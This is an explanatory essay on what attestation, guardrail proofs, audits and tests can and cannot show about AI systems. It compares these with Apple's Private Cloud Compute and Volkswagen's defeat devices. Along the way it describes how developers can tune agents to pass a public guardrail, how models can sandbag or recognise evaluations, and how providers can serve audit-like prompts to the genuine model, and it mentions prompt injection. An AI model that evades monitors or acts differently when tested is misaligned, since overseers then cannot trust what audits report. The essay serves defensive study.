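A guardrail can run correctly and still let harmful content through. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and AI systems, it missed 46% of the unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). An agent that used this guardrail could attach a valid proof that it ran to every response it had wrongly passed.

Llama Guard also passed 89% of the safe items. A safe item was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.89 / 0.46). A valid proof that the guardrail ran can't make its verdict more informative.

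The published accuracy figures imply that about 22% of the test items were unsafe. If an agent's draft responses contained the same share of unsafe content and the guardrail were equally accurate on them, about 13% of the responses that passed would be unsafe. A user without proof who thinks the guardrail is as likely to have run as not should expect about 18% of responses to be unsafe. Proof that it ran lowers that estimate by about five percentage points, and lowering it further would take a better guardrail.

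This calculation assumes that the developer isn't trying to defeat the guardrail. The guardrail's code must be public for users to compute the expected Measurement, so a dishonest developer can study it, experiment in private and adjust the secret agent until misleading responses pass. If all unsafe responses passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall to about 0.9, and a pass would no longer be evidence of safety. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice while providing a valid proof for each response.

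The paper therefore warns that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The proof works best against a developer who forgot to switch the guardrail on, misconfigured it, or left it out to save money, and much less well against one willing to put effort into deception.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails considered best practice, which researchers would establish through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. They expect most casual users to rely on the researchers' judgment. This is sensible, but confidence in safety then has to come from evidence about the guardrail that the hardware does not supply.

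The same gap exists wherever an AI system makes a judgment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. An auditor could confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rubric on the unmodified application, and that nobody changed the score afterward. The attestation can't show whether the rubric is fair, so a rubric that favors well-known universities would pass the same audit. Bicakci therefore leaves fairness to bias analyses and other separate checks, and the final decision to a human panel.

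### Two early attempts to attest properties

Researchers have long wanted attestation to cover how a program behaves as well as which program is running. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz considered the failure to cover behavior the most serious shortcoming of existing methods. They also found hashes awkward to manage, because users install different combinations of patches and each has a different hash.

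Their alternative is a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and can examine them while they run. The remote party specifies a property, and the virtual machine checks or enforces it. For example, the property might be that a program uses only a restricted interface that blocks arbitrary network connections. The remote party could also send its own analysis code for the virtual machine to run. The virtual machine itself and everything beneath it still need standard attestation.

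This approach lets the party that bears the risk choose the property, but it works only for properties that a computer can check. Haldar and colleagues relied on portable code, such as Java bytecode, which retains a lot of readable structure. A language model's weights have no comparable structure to analyze.

In the same year, *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* proposed giving the decision to a trusted third party. Sadeghi and Stüble, who wrote the paper, worried that companies would use attestation to exclude competitors, for example by refusing to send films to any computer that ran Linux. In their scheme, the third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it has some property, such as keeping programs strictly separate. The computer then proves that it has a certified configuration without revealing which one.

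Sadeghi and Stüble leave open how the third party would evaluate the property, and say that determining such properties in practice is "difficult, if not impossible". Their cryptography can bind a certificate to a configuration, but the certificate is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. The third party also has to revoke certificates when someone discovers a flaw.

### Attesting a test result

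For AI models, a more practical approach is to run a test inside a TEE and attest the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for an auditor and a company that do not trust each other. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the company cannot train the model on them.

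The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The auditor and the company then send their encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log. The statement binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the company later offers the model to users, another enclave checks the model's hash and runs the model only if the hash matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

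This prevents a company from having one model audited and serving another, but it doesn't ensure that the model behaves in use as it did in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and confirming that the weights are identical doesn't prevent this.

The prototype also had to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, because of memory limits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). The design lets a company audit the compressed version, deploy the full one, and prove that the first was made from the second. The gap in scores suggests that such an audit is at best a rough guide to how the full model behaves.

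The prototype was expensive to run. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors, not the enclave, with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

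### Attesting how a model was made and used

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use such a GPU, together with an Intel TEE, and extend attestation from tests to training, fine-tuning and conversations. They define a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For an evaluation, the property is

score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test data)

where the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. The Evidence contains hashes of all four items and a statement from the GPU about its own configuration. A verifier can also combine several proofs, for example to establish that a response came from a model that somebody had fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

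Training data can be too large for the TEE's protected memory, so the program has to read records from an ordinary disk, often in random order. An attacker who controls the disk could alter a record after the TEE had hashed the dataset. The TEE therefore hashes each record, together with its position i in the dataset, at the moment it reads it, and multiplies the results:

H(dataset) = h(record₁, 1) × h(record₂, 2) × … × h(recordₙ, n)

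The multiplication is modulo a large prime. The order in which the program reads the records doesn't affect the product, but replacing a record or moving it to another position does.

The proportion of time this method adds depends on how much other work the system is doing. Training a small model took about 6% longer, and fine-tuning larger ones took at most about 2% longer. But proving a single prompt to Llama 3.1 raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the system had to hash the whole model. That is an increase of almost 200%, though Chantasantitam and colleagues report it as an overhead of 66% by dividing the added time by the new total. In a conversation of 50 prompts, the system hashes the model only once, and the increase was about 13%. All these figures compare runs inside a TEE, so they exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

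A verifier who receives these hashes needs Reference Values to compare them with, such as the hash of an approved dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that a trusted authority supplies these values. They used a formal verification tool to confirm that an attacker within their threat model cannot forge or replay the Evidence. The authority or the verifier must still judge whether the dataset deserved approval, or whether a high MMLU score matters for the model's intended use.

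Hashes of inputs and outputs also don't show everything that happened in between. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that such Evidence is static. An attacker who got inside the TEE could corrupt a model's weights after the Measurement, or interfere with the component that chooses which of several models answers a request.

### Attesting each action of an agent

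*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests an agent's actions as it works. The system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before releasing them. It mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over an agent through instructions hidden in a web page or document.

Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and writes a plan listing the exact tool calls the agent should make, the operating-system functions it may use, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. A monitor inside the TEE compares each proposed tool call with the plan and blocks any that differ. It records every action and verdict in a hash chain, and the hardware signs the end of the chain. The agent can call tools only through the monitor that writes this record, whereas an operator who keeps a signed log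 can omit an action without leaving a trace.

For tool calls, the comparison is exact, and in tests the monitor blocked every deviation and allowed every planned call. But it cannot observe what a tool does internally. In 100 cases of unauthorized operating-system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74, and filters in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware's signature doesn't directly cover those filters, so a regulator cannot use it to confirm that they were in place. Duddu and colleagues have a fix in mind but have not yet built it.

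Privacy law requires judgment. A hospital's agent may be allowed to send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company, although the tool call is almost identical. Another language model therefore decides whether each disclosure complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Duddu and colleagues tested it with three different models as the agent, on a pool of 75 compliant and 75 non-compliant cases:

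| Model acting as the agent | Non-compliant disclosures blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 96% |
| Ministral 3 | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 | 81.8% | 92.5% |

With Gemma as the agent, a disclosure that complied is about 5 times as likely to pass as one that didn't (92.5 / 18.2). This likelihood ratio is considerably better than Llama Guard's 1.9 on ToxicChat, though the tasks differ and the sample is small. The attestation proves which model judged the disclosure, what information it received and what it answered. Duddu and colleagues call the correctness of that answer "an empirical property" of the judge, and regulators would have to test it separately.

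All this adds less than 1% to the running time of an agent that is already in a TEE, and in earlier benchmarks the TEE itself added less than 7%, so running time is no longer a strong argument against attesting an agent's actions. It is harder to decide what to compare those actions with. One language model writes the plan and another interprets the law, so an agent can follow a bad plan exactly and its record will show no errors.

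Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators set a maximum share of blocked actions and approve an agent for release only if it stays below that limit. The limit would be easy to check, but a low share of blocked actions could mean that the agent behaved well or that the judge missed its violations. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to choose its own test cases, with correct answers it already knows.

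## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the service that iPhones, iPads and Macs use for AI requests too demanding for their own chips, such as summarizing an email. Its servers have to decrypt a request to answer it. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the design document that accompanied the 2024 announcement, Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request, delete it afterward and never make it available to anyone but the user, not even Apple's staff.

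When it launched, PCC had no outside party comparable to Amazon, which users of proof-of-guardrail can rely on to vouch for a developer's code. Apple designed the chips, wrote the server software, published the Reference Values and wrote the phone software that does the checking.

| Role or input | Who provides it | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | A PCC server with Apple's chip and operating system | The server software, which Apple publishes |
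| Endorser | Apple, which certifies each server's keys | Audit reports on how Apple prepares the servers |
| Reference Values | Apple, in a public transparency log | The log |
| Verifier | The user's device, running Apple's software | The program on their own devices, and part of its source code |
| Relying Party | The user, although Apple's software decides when to send a request | A record on the device of the servers' attestations |

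Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review from the week of the announcement, praised the design but pointed out that "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple could sign a version of the server software that records requests and list its Measurement in the log, and every iPhone would accept it. The cryptography does not prevent this. The arrangement avoids being fully circular only because phones refuse software that Apple has not listed publicly, and outsiders can inspect what it lists.

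### How a phone decides to send a request

Apple measures each release of the server software and records the measurement in the log. A server can run only code that Apple has signed, and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, prevents anyone from changing that code while the server is running. The server attests to its measurement and its public encryption key.

Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's certificate and looks for the server's measurement in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can read it. According to Apple's support pages, if the phone finds inconsistencies in the log, it keeps the request on the device and alerts the user. An unlisted release would therefore receive no requests, which makes the log a considerably stronger assurance than a promise to publish each release.

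Other parts of the design limit what a listed release can do with the data. The servers have no remote shell that an engineer could use to inspect them, and the only logs and metrics that can leave them are in formats Apple has approved in advance. On every restart, the Secure Enclave discards the keys to the server's storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable. Another company runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address, and the system that assigns requests to servers receives no information identifying the sender, so an attacker who had captured a few servers could not direct a particular person's requests to them.

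### What the public log adds

Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). A phone that knows the third entry can compute the root from these and compare it with the signed root. In a log of a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 hashes. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can also demand proof that the current log extends the earlier one, which the operator can't provide if it has changed or deleted any of the earlier entries.

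The log commits Apple to showing everyone the same record of its software releases. Otherwise, Apple could let researchers inspect a harmless release and run a different one for a particular journalist. The log requires a public entry for that second release, and Apple has promised to publish the matching software image within 90 days, or sooner if an update is available. Apple could not substitute a harmless image, because its hash would not match the entry. A bad release might still handle requests for up to three months before any outsider could examine it, but the entry would remain as evidence.

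A dishonest operator could try to avoid this by showing different logs to different readers, as with chains of receipts. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that catching this requires either readers who compare what they have seen or independent witnesses. Apple's devices keep a record that users could compare with a researcher's copy of the log, but few users are likely to do so.

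Public commitment can partly replace a separate Verifier, but its value depends on how closely outsiders inspect the releases. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of discovering a release that secretly records requests. Five years without a discovery would be about 1.7 times as likely if Apple were honest as if it had been recording requests all along (1 / 0.9⁵). With a 50% chance each year, it would be 32 times as likely. The risk of exposure may also deter a company from cheating, though this is harder to quantify.

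Apple has done a good deal to raise those odds. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run the server software, modify it and send it test requests. The company also released the source code of some important components, including the program on the phone that checks the servers, and offered rewards of up to $1,000,000 for finding serious flaws.

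### What outsiders have found

The research environment has led to at least one important discovery. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by a researcher at the security company Sentry, describes a flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server as it starts. An attacker could use it to write files with full privileges and redirect the server's telemetry to another machine. Apple says in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) that an attacker in a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw in a later release and paid $150,000, matching the maximum it had advertised for an attack that exposes user data from such a position.

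The flawed program was genuine Apple software, so checking it against the log would not have exposed the problem. Publication helped because somebody studied the software, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would do so promptly. A validation step that could have blocked the attack was empty in the source code that Apple had already published.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the client on a Mac and an iPhone and found that it uses Apple's published protocol, with some deviations. They then altered the tokens a device sends to show that it may use the service. Each request carries a long-lived token and a one-time token, and Apple's documentation describes a check that the second derives from the first. The servers accepted requests that paired tokens from two different devices, so this check was evidently not running.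 The servers also accepted the same one-time token between two and five times, and accepted a long-lived token with a blank signature, although the published source code verifies that signature.

These gaps don't give an intruder access to anyone's requests. They matter because outsiders proved that the live service differed from Apple's account of it. They also complicate the idea that a Measurement identifies what a server does. Dittmar and colleagues conclude that the signature check exists but seems to be inactive. A setting may explain this. Apple can change some of a server's settings while it runs, according to a copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Two servers with identical code could then behave differently.

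Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This is weak evidence that the servers kept nothing, because a server that saved every request could give the same answers.

### What users still take on trust

The client is the hardest part to verify. The log lists server software, so it would not reveal an iPhone update that weakened the phone's check of those servers. Researchers can examine the update, but Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, which would let them compile the published source code and confirm that it produces the program on the phone. Dittmar and colleagues had to work from the compiled program, and their results apply only to the versions they studied. They also found that the device decides whether to send a request to PCC and doesn't tell the user, and that no setting restricts Apple's AI features to the device.

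Apple publishes every production server image but only part of the source code. The images also lack symbols, the names programmers give to functions, which makes them much slower to read. A researcher can confirm that an image matches the log and still be unsure what parts of it do.

The hardware is even harder to check. Apple could fake an attestation without breaking its own chips, because it decides which keys to certify and could certify one that it also held outside a chip. To make this less likely, Apple photographs the components at the factory, has several teams cross-check each server on arrival, and lets an outside observer monitor the process. It also commissions an independent audit of how it prepares and protects the servers, and publishes a new report every quarter. The audit supports the Endorser's part of the claim, but Apple states that the auditor gives no assurance about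 the company's AI services, so users cannot rely on the audit to learn what the software does with a prompt.

### A server that returns the right photo and keeps a copy

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small demonstration of this last problem. They studied Apple Reference Image, which Apple introduced in September 2026 to show that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to PCC, which checks the camera's signature and turns the image into a signed JPEG. PCC needs access to the pixels to do this, and raw images with verified camera data would be valuable for training AI models.

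Husain and Nguyen could not run their own software on Apple's servers, so they wrote two server programs that imitate the relevant steps. Both process a photo and return it. The second also runs one training step on a copy of the photo shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and saves part of the resulting gradient, the numbers used to adjust a neural network's weights. Husain and Nguyen entered both programs' Measurements in a log and sent each program 27 photos. The client accepted both programs every time, and the photos they returned were identical byte for byte. When the second program was removed from the log, the client rejected it.

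The saved gradient took up about 48 kilobytes per photo and amounted to a copy of the reduced image. For a neuron in the first layer of their network, with input x, the gradients of the weights and of the bias satisfy

gradient of weights = (gradient of bias) × x

so dividing the first by the second gives x, the pixels themselves. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006. In a separate test with files of 1 to 94 megabytes, saving the gradient added between 3 and 57 milliseconds, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

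The demonstration shows that users cannot conclude that the server kept nothing just because their phone accepted it and they got the right result. Both observations are equally probable for the two programs, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Any evidence that the server keeps nothing has to come from people who inspect the software, and anyone who read the second program would find the extra step. The demonstration does not show what Apple actually does, and its outcome follows almost directly from the decision to log both programs. On PCC, the saved copy would also become unreadable at the next restart unless it left the server through an approved channel.

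Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple turn off lasting storage and outbound connections for this task wherever possible, and have independent reviewers verify those restrictions. Verifying restrictions seems more practical than confirming that a program never learns from its input, because reviewers can check a list of permissions more easily than they can interpret a neural network.

Some AI services cannot block all outgoing data, because an agent may need to search the web or call another company's software. For such cases, Shiina and colleagues built a system that requires the service to log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason before any user data leaves the protected area. Users can read this log. The system also ties the service to a single log, so that the provider cannot record disclosures in one and show users another. Logging added 0.44% to the running time on a benchmark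 of agent tasks. Users still depend on a reviewer to confirm that the code cannot send data out without logging it.

### Google as supplier and host

Apple's control of PCC decreased in 2026. In January, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centers, on machines with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

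This partly answers the objection that Apple owns all the attestation keys. Apple says that attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. It also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service, so a machine from outside the fleet should not be able to join. However, Apple cautioned that the full protections would arrive gradually during a preview period over the summer.

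Apple alone still approves the software, and a release that recorded requests would pass attestation on Google's machines as it would on Apple's. Google's involvement therefore strengthens the evidence about the hardware but does not resolve the question raised by Husain and Nguyen.

MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025) describes Google's Private AI Compute as extremely similar to PCC. Phones use remote attestation before they connect, and Google promises that its engineers cannot see the data. Meta's Private Processing takes a similar approach to AI features in WhatsApp. Like Apple, both companies supply the software that handles the data they promise to keep private, so users need outsiders who have access to the running software and the skill and motive to read it.

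These services are also starting to keep more data. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced persistent storage for user data across devices. The contents page of Apple's security guide now lists an agent that keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next. A system designed to keep data is harder to review than one that erases everything, because the reviewer also has to establish who can unlock the data, for what purpose and for how long.

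### When the operator holds the machine

Everything so far assumes that the hardware protects its keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still passed the manufacturers' own trust checks. With these keys, they could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE protection.

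The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel and AMD responded that their threat models exclude such physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a mitigation.

For many customers this threat model is reasonable. A hospital that rents a cloud server may worry mostly about hackers and other customers on the same machine, and the cloud company's locks and guards keep both groups out of the data center. But they don't keep out the cloud company itself. According to SecurityWeek, the makers of these technologies intend them to protect data even from malicious insiders. Yet the threat model leaves out insiders with access to the building.

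The exclusion therefore matters most when the attestation is meant to reassure people about the operator. A developer who rents an enclave from Amazon never touches the machine, so the exclusion matters little to a user of proof-of-guardrail. But an AI company that attests to its own conduct from Intel or AMD servers in its own building has the physical access and administrator rights that the attack requires. If $1,000 of equipment lets almost any dishonest operator produce a valid attestation, the attestation is hardly evidence of honesty. A regulator could restore some of its value by having someone else host the machines, or by sealing and inspecting them.

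Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes physical attackers in PCC's threat model. Its main defense is to prevent an attacker who captures a few servers from choosing whose requests reach them. This works well against a thief or a corrupt technician, but a company that controls every server already receives every request without having to steer any.

Google has physical access to its own machines. It also makes the Titan chip, so a user who distrusted Google would have to discount that root of trust and rely on Intel and Nvidia, whose attestations the researchers had defeated. Apple says it does not rely on those technologies alone, and that its attestation and its ban on privileged access also cover the host's operating system, which makes the attack harder to carry out unnoticed. Google would also risk a major contract and its reputation as a cloud provider. These are good reasons to think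 such an attack unlikely, but the risk to Google matters only through its incentives, which no attestation from the machine can confirm.

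## Volkswagen's emissions tests

From model year 2009 on, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. NOx contributes to smog and to respiratory illness, including asthma attacks. The laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars contained software that detected the test and reduced emissions until the test ended.

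### How a carmaker obtained its certificate

Every new car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets federal emission standards. According to EPA's *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory*, carmakers do most of the testing at their own facilities. The agency then audits their data and retests some of the vehicles.

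According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the carmaker runs the car through five standard tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, while instruments analyze the exhaust. Federal regulations specify how fast the car must go at every moment. The main test, which simulates city driving, lasts 1,874 seconds, and anyone can look up its speed profile.

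The carmaker must also disclose any part of the design, including software, that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these parts are legal, for example if they protect the engine from damage. A part that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is a "defeat device", and EPA cannot certify a car that has one.

Carmakers must later test privately owned cars at low and high mileage and report the results. EPA also checks cars already in use, but only a few dozen a year, according to *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues, 2016).

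The certificate was therefore only partly a self-issued claim. Volkswagen produced most of the Evidence, but EPA was a separate Verifier that had its own laboratory and could refuse certification. However, EPA depended on Volkswagen to disclose the software, and its retests followed the same published speed profiles.

### Software that recognized the test

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits in 2006. When they realized they could not meet the NOx limit and also attract enough customers, they decided to cheat. Their software compared the car's movement with the published speed profiles used in emissions tests. If it found a match, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise, the car ran in a mode with much weaker emission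 controls.

The weaker controls probably made the cars more attractive to drive. Canis and colleagues cite *Consumer Reports* tests in which two Volkswagen diesels used noticeably more fuel with their full emission controls on.

Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in the cleaner mode. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in its road mode and switched to the cleaner mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to turn on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars and told regulators that it would improve durability and emissions.

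### Three cars on California roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research organization, had noticed that some European diesels passed their laboratory tests but emitted much more NOx on the road. It commissioned West Virginia University to find out whether this also happened in the United States, where the limits were stricter.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including a highway near Los Angeles, city streets in three cities and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the standard city test at the California regulator's laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

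| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B, which treats the exhaust with urea | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, about 40% of the limit |
| C, which also uses urea | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not part of the laboratory tests |

The report did not name the manufacturers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified cars A and B as Volkswagens, and Canis and colleagues identified the car that met the limit as a BMW. The BMW's results suggest that a diesel could stay within the limit in most ordinary driving.

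Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones. The portable instruments did not cause the discrepancy either, because when car B ran the standard test with both sets of equipment attached, the two NOx totals agreed to within about 10%.

On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, car B averaged about six times the emissions limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on. An outsider who had tested it only on those stretches would have concluded that it complied.

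The study established that the cars behaved differently on the road but not why, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Regulators took more than a year to find the cause. They ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees supplied data that pointed to harmless technical problems. The company admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

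The EPA issued a notice of violation that month. It covered roughly 482,000 cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second notice in November added cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. By the time Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, the total had reached about 590,000 cars.

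### Accurate readings and a false inference

A signature on Volkswagen's test results would have shown, correctly, that the company vouched for the readings and that nobody had altered them. It would not have prevented the mistake, which was to infer from those readings what the car would emit on the road.

A hash of the engine software would not have helped much either, because the laboratory car and a customer's car could run the same program, which contained both modes. Someone who read the code might have found the second mode, and Apple invites this kind of inspection by publishing its server software. EPA instead relied on Volkswagen to declare the second mode.

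EPA's retests could expose a carmaker that invented its data, but a car with a defeat device would pass them as easily as it passed the carmaker's own tests. Suppose 98% of compliant designs and 5% of non-compliant ones pass a test, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19.6 in favor of compliance. If a fifth of the non-compliant designs contain a defeat device that always works, 24% of all non-compliant designs pass, and the ratio falls to about 4.1. When EPA repeats the test, about 84% of the non-compliant designs that passed the first time pass again. A second pass therefore has a ratio of only about 1.2, even though an independent agency ran the test with accurate instruments.

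If the software did not recognize a road test of the same accuracy, that test would still have a ratio of 19.6. West Virginia University's tests were so informative because the researchers chose conditions that Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared for. The researchers' independence helped mainly because it left them free to choose those conditions.

According to the EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency said it missed the fraud because diesels were a tiny part of the market, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and the agency used only standard tests. Experts the inspectors consulted agreed that there had been no clear warning sign, and noted that people had expected the heavy American penalties to deter cheating.

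EPA could not have known what Volkswagen was doing, but it seems to have had good reason to think that some manufacturer might design for the test. The agency had accused Volkswagen of failing to disclose two defeat devices on about 25,000 cars in the 1970s. In 1998 it settled defeat-device cases with makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, covering about 1.3 million engines according to figures listed by Canis and colleagues.

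Since 2015, EPA has supplemented its standard tests with variations on them, new driving cycles, and road tests using portable instruments. It warned carmakers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter. The new tests soon led EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

The standard tests are still useful because their fixed speed profile lets different laboratories compare results, and unpredictable tests do not allow this comparison. A regulator can use the fixed test to rank cars and an unpredictable one to check whether the ranking holds outside the laboratory.

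### When users get a different AI model from the one tested

An AI company can create a similar gap without software that recognizes a test, by submitting one model for testing and releasing another. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that Meta offered for download. Meta's announcement called the entry experimental, but a reader could easily assume that the score described the downloadable model. LMArena later tested the downloadable model too, and it ranked far lower.

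Like Volkswagen's laboratory readings, the votes in the first test were genuine. Outsiders could run the released model themselves because Meta had published its weights. They usually can't do this with a model available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send prompts and receive answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer might detect that an API provider had substituted a cheaper model. A provider might serve a model with 70 billion parameters instead of the advertised 405 billion, or a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. It might also switch models for an innocent reason, such as heavy demand.

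Cai and colleagues first trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions. The programs were between about 49% and 52% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same method had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80% accuracy.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. The models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantization were reliable. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

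A more sophisticated test compares many answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy and y and y′ are answers from the API, the test computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average and k counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers match across the two sources as often as within each one, and the result is close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together and recalculates it.

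Cai and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For smaller models, it detected quantized substitutes less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than chance. The test did better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by sending only some requests to the substitute.

The provider's best strategy, and the one closest to Volkswagen's, is to look for prompts that resemble an audit, such as questions from a known benchmark. It can send those to the genuine model while other customers get the substitute. Any test that relies on known prompts will then correctly measure the genuine model but mislead the auditor about the service.

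Some providers also supply log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, which give an auditor much stronger evidence than text alone. In March 2025, however, several large providers did not offer them, and a provider that recognizes an audit could supply genuine scores only during the audit.

Researchers have since turned to relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a detection method on 16 models from 10 families. The method checks for complete substitution and also estimates what share of requests a relay sends to a different model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses the related problem that customers who pay for a certain amount of reasoning cannot easily tell whether the provider supplied it.

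Methods that need a trusted copy are most useful against resellers. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the original developer's or, if the model is downloadable, with those from a copy the auditor runs. If the developer of a secret model substitutes a cheaper one, the auditor has nowhere else to get a genuine copy.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even if developers deploy the same model they tested, it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the recognition software deliberately, but a language model can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it. A disclosure rule like the one for cars would miss any case the developer didn't know about.

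*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the interaction served a real need or tested the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

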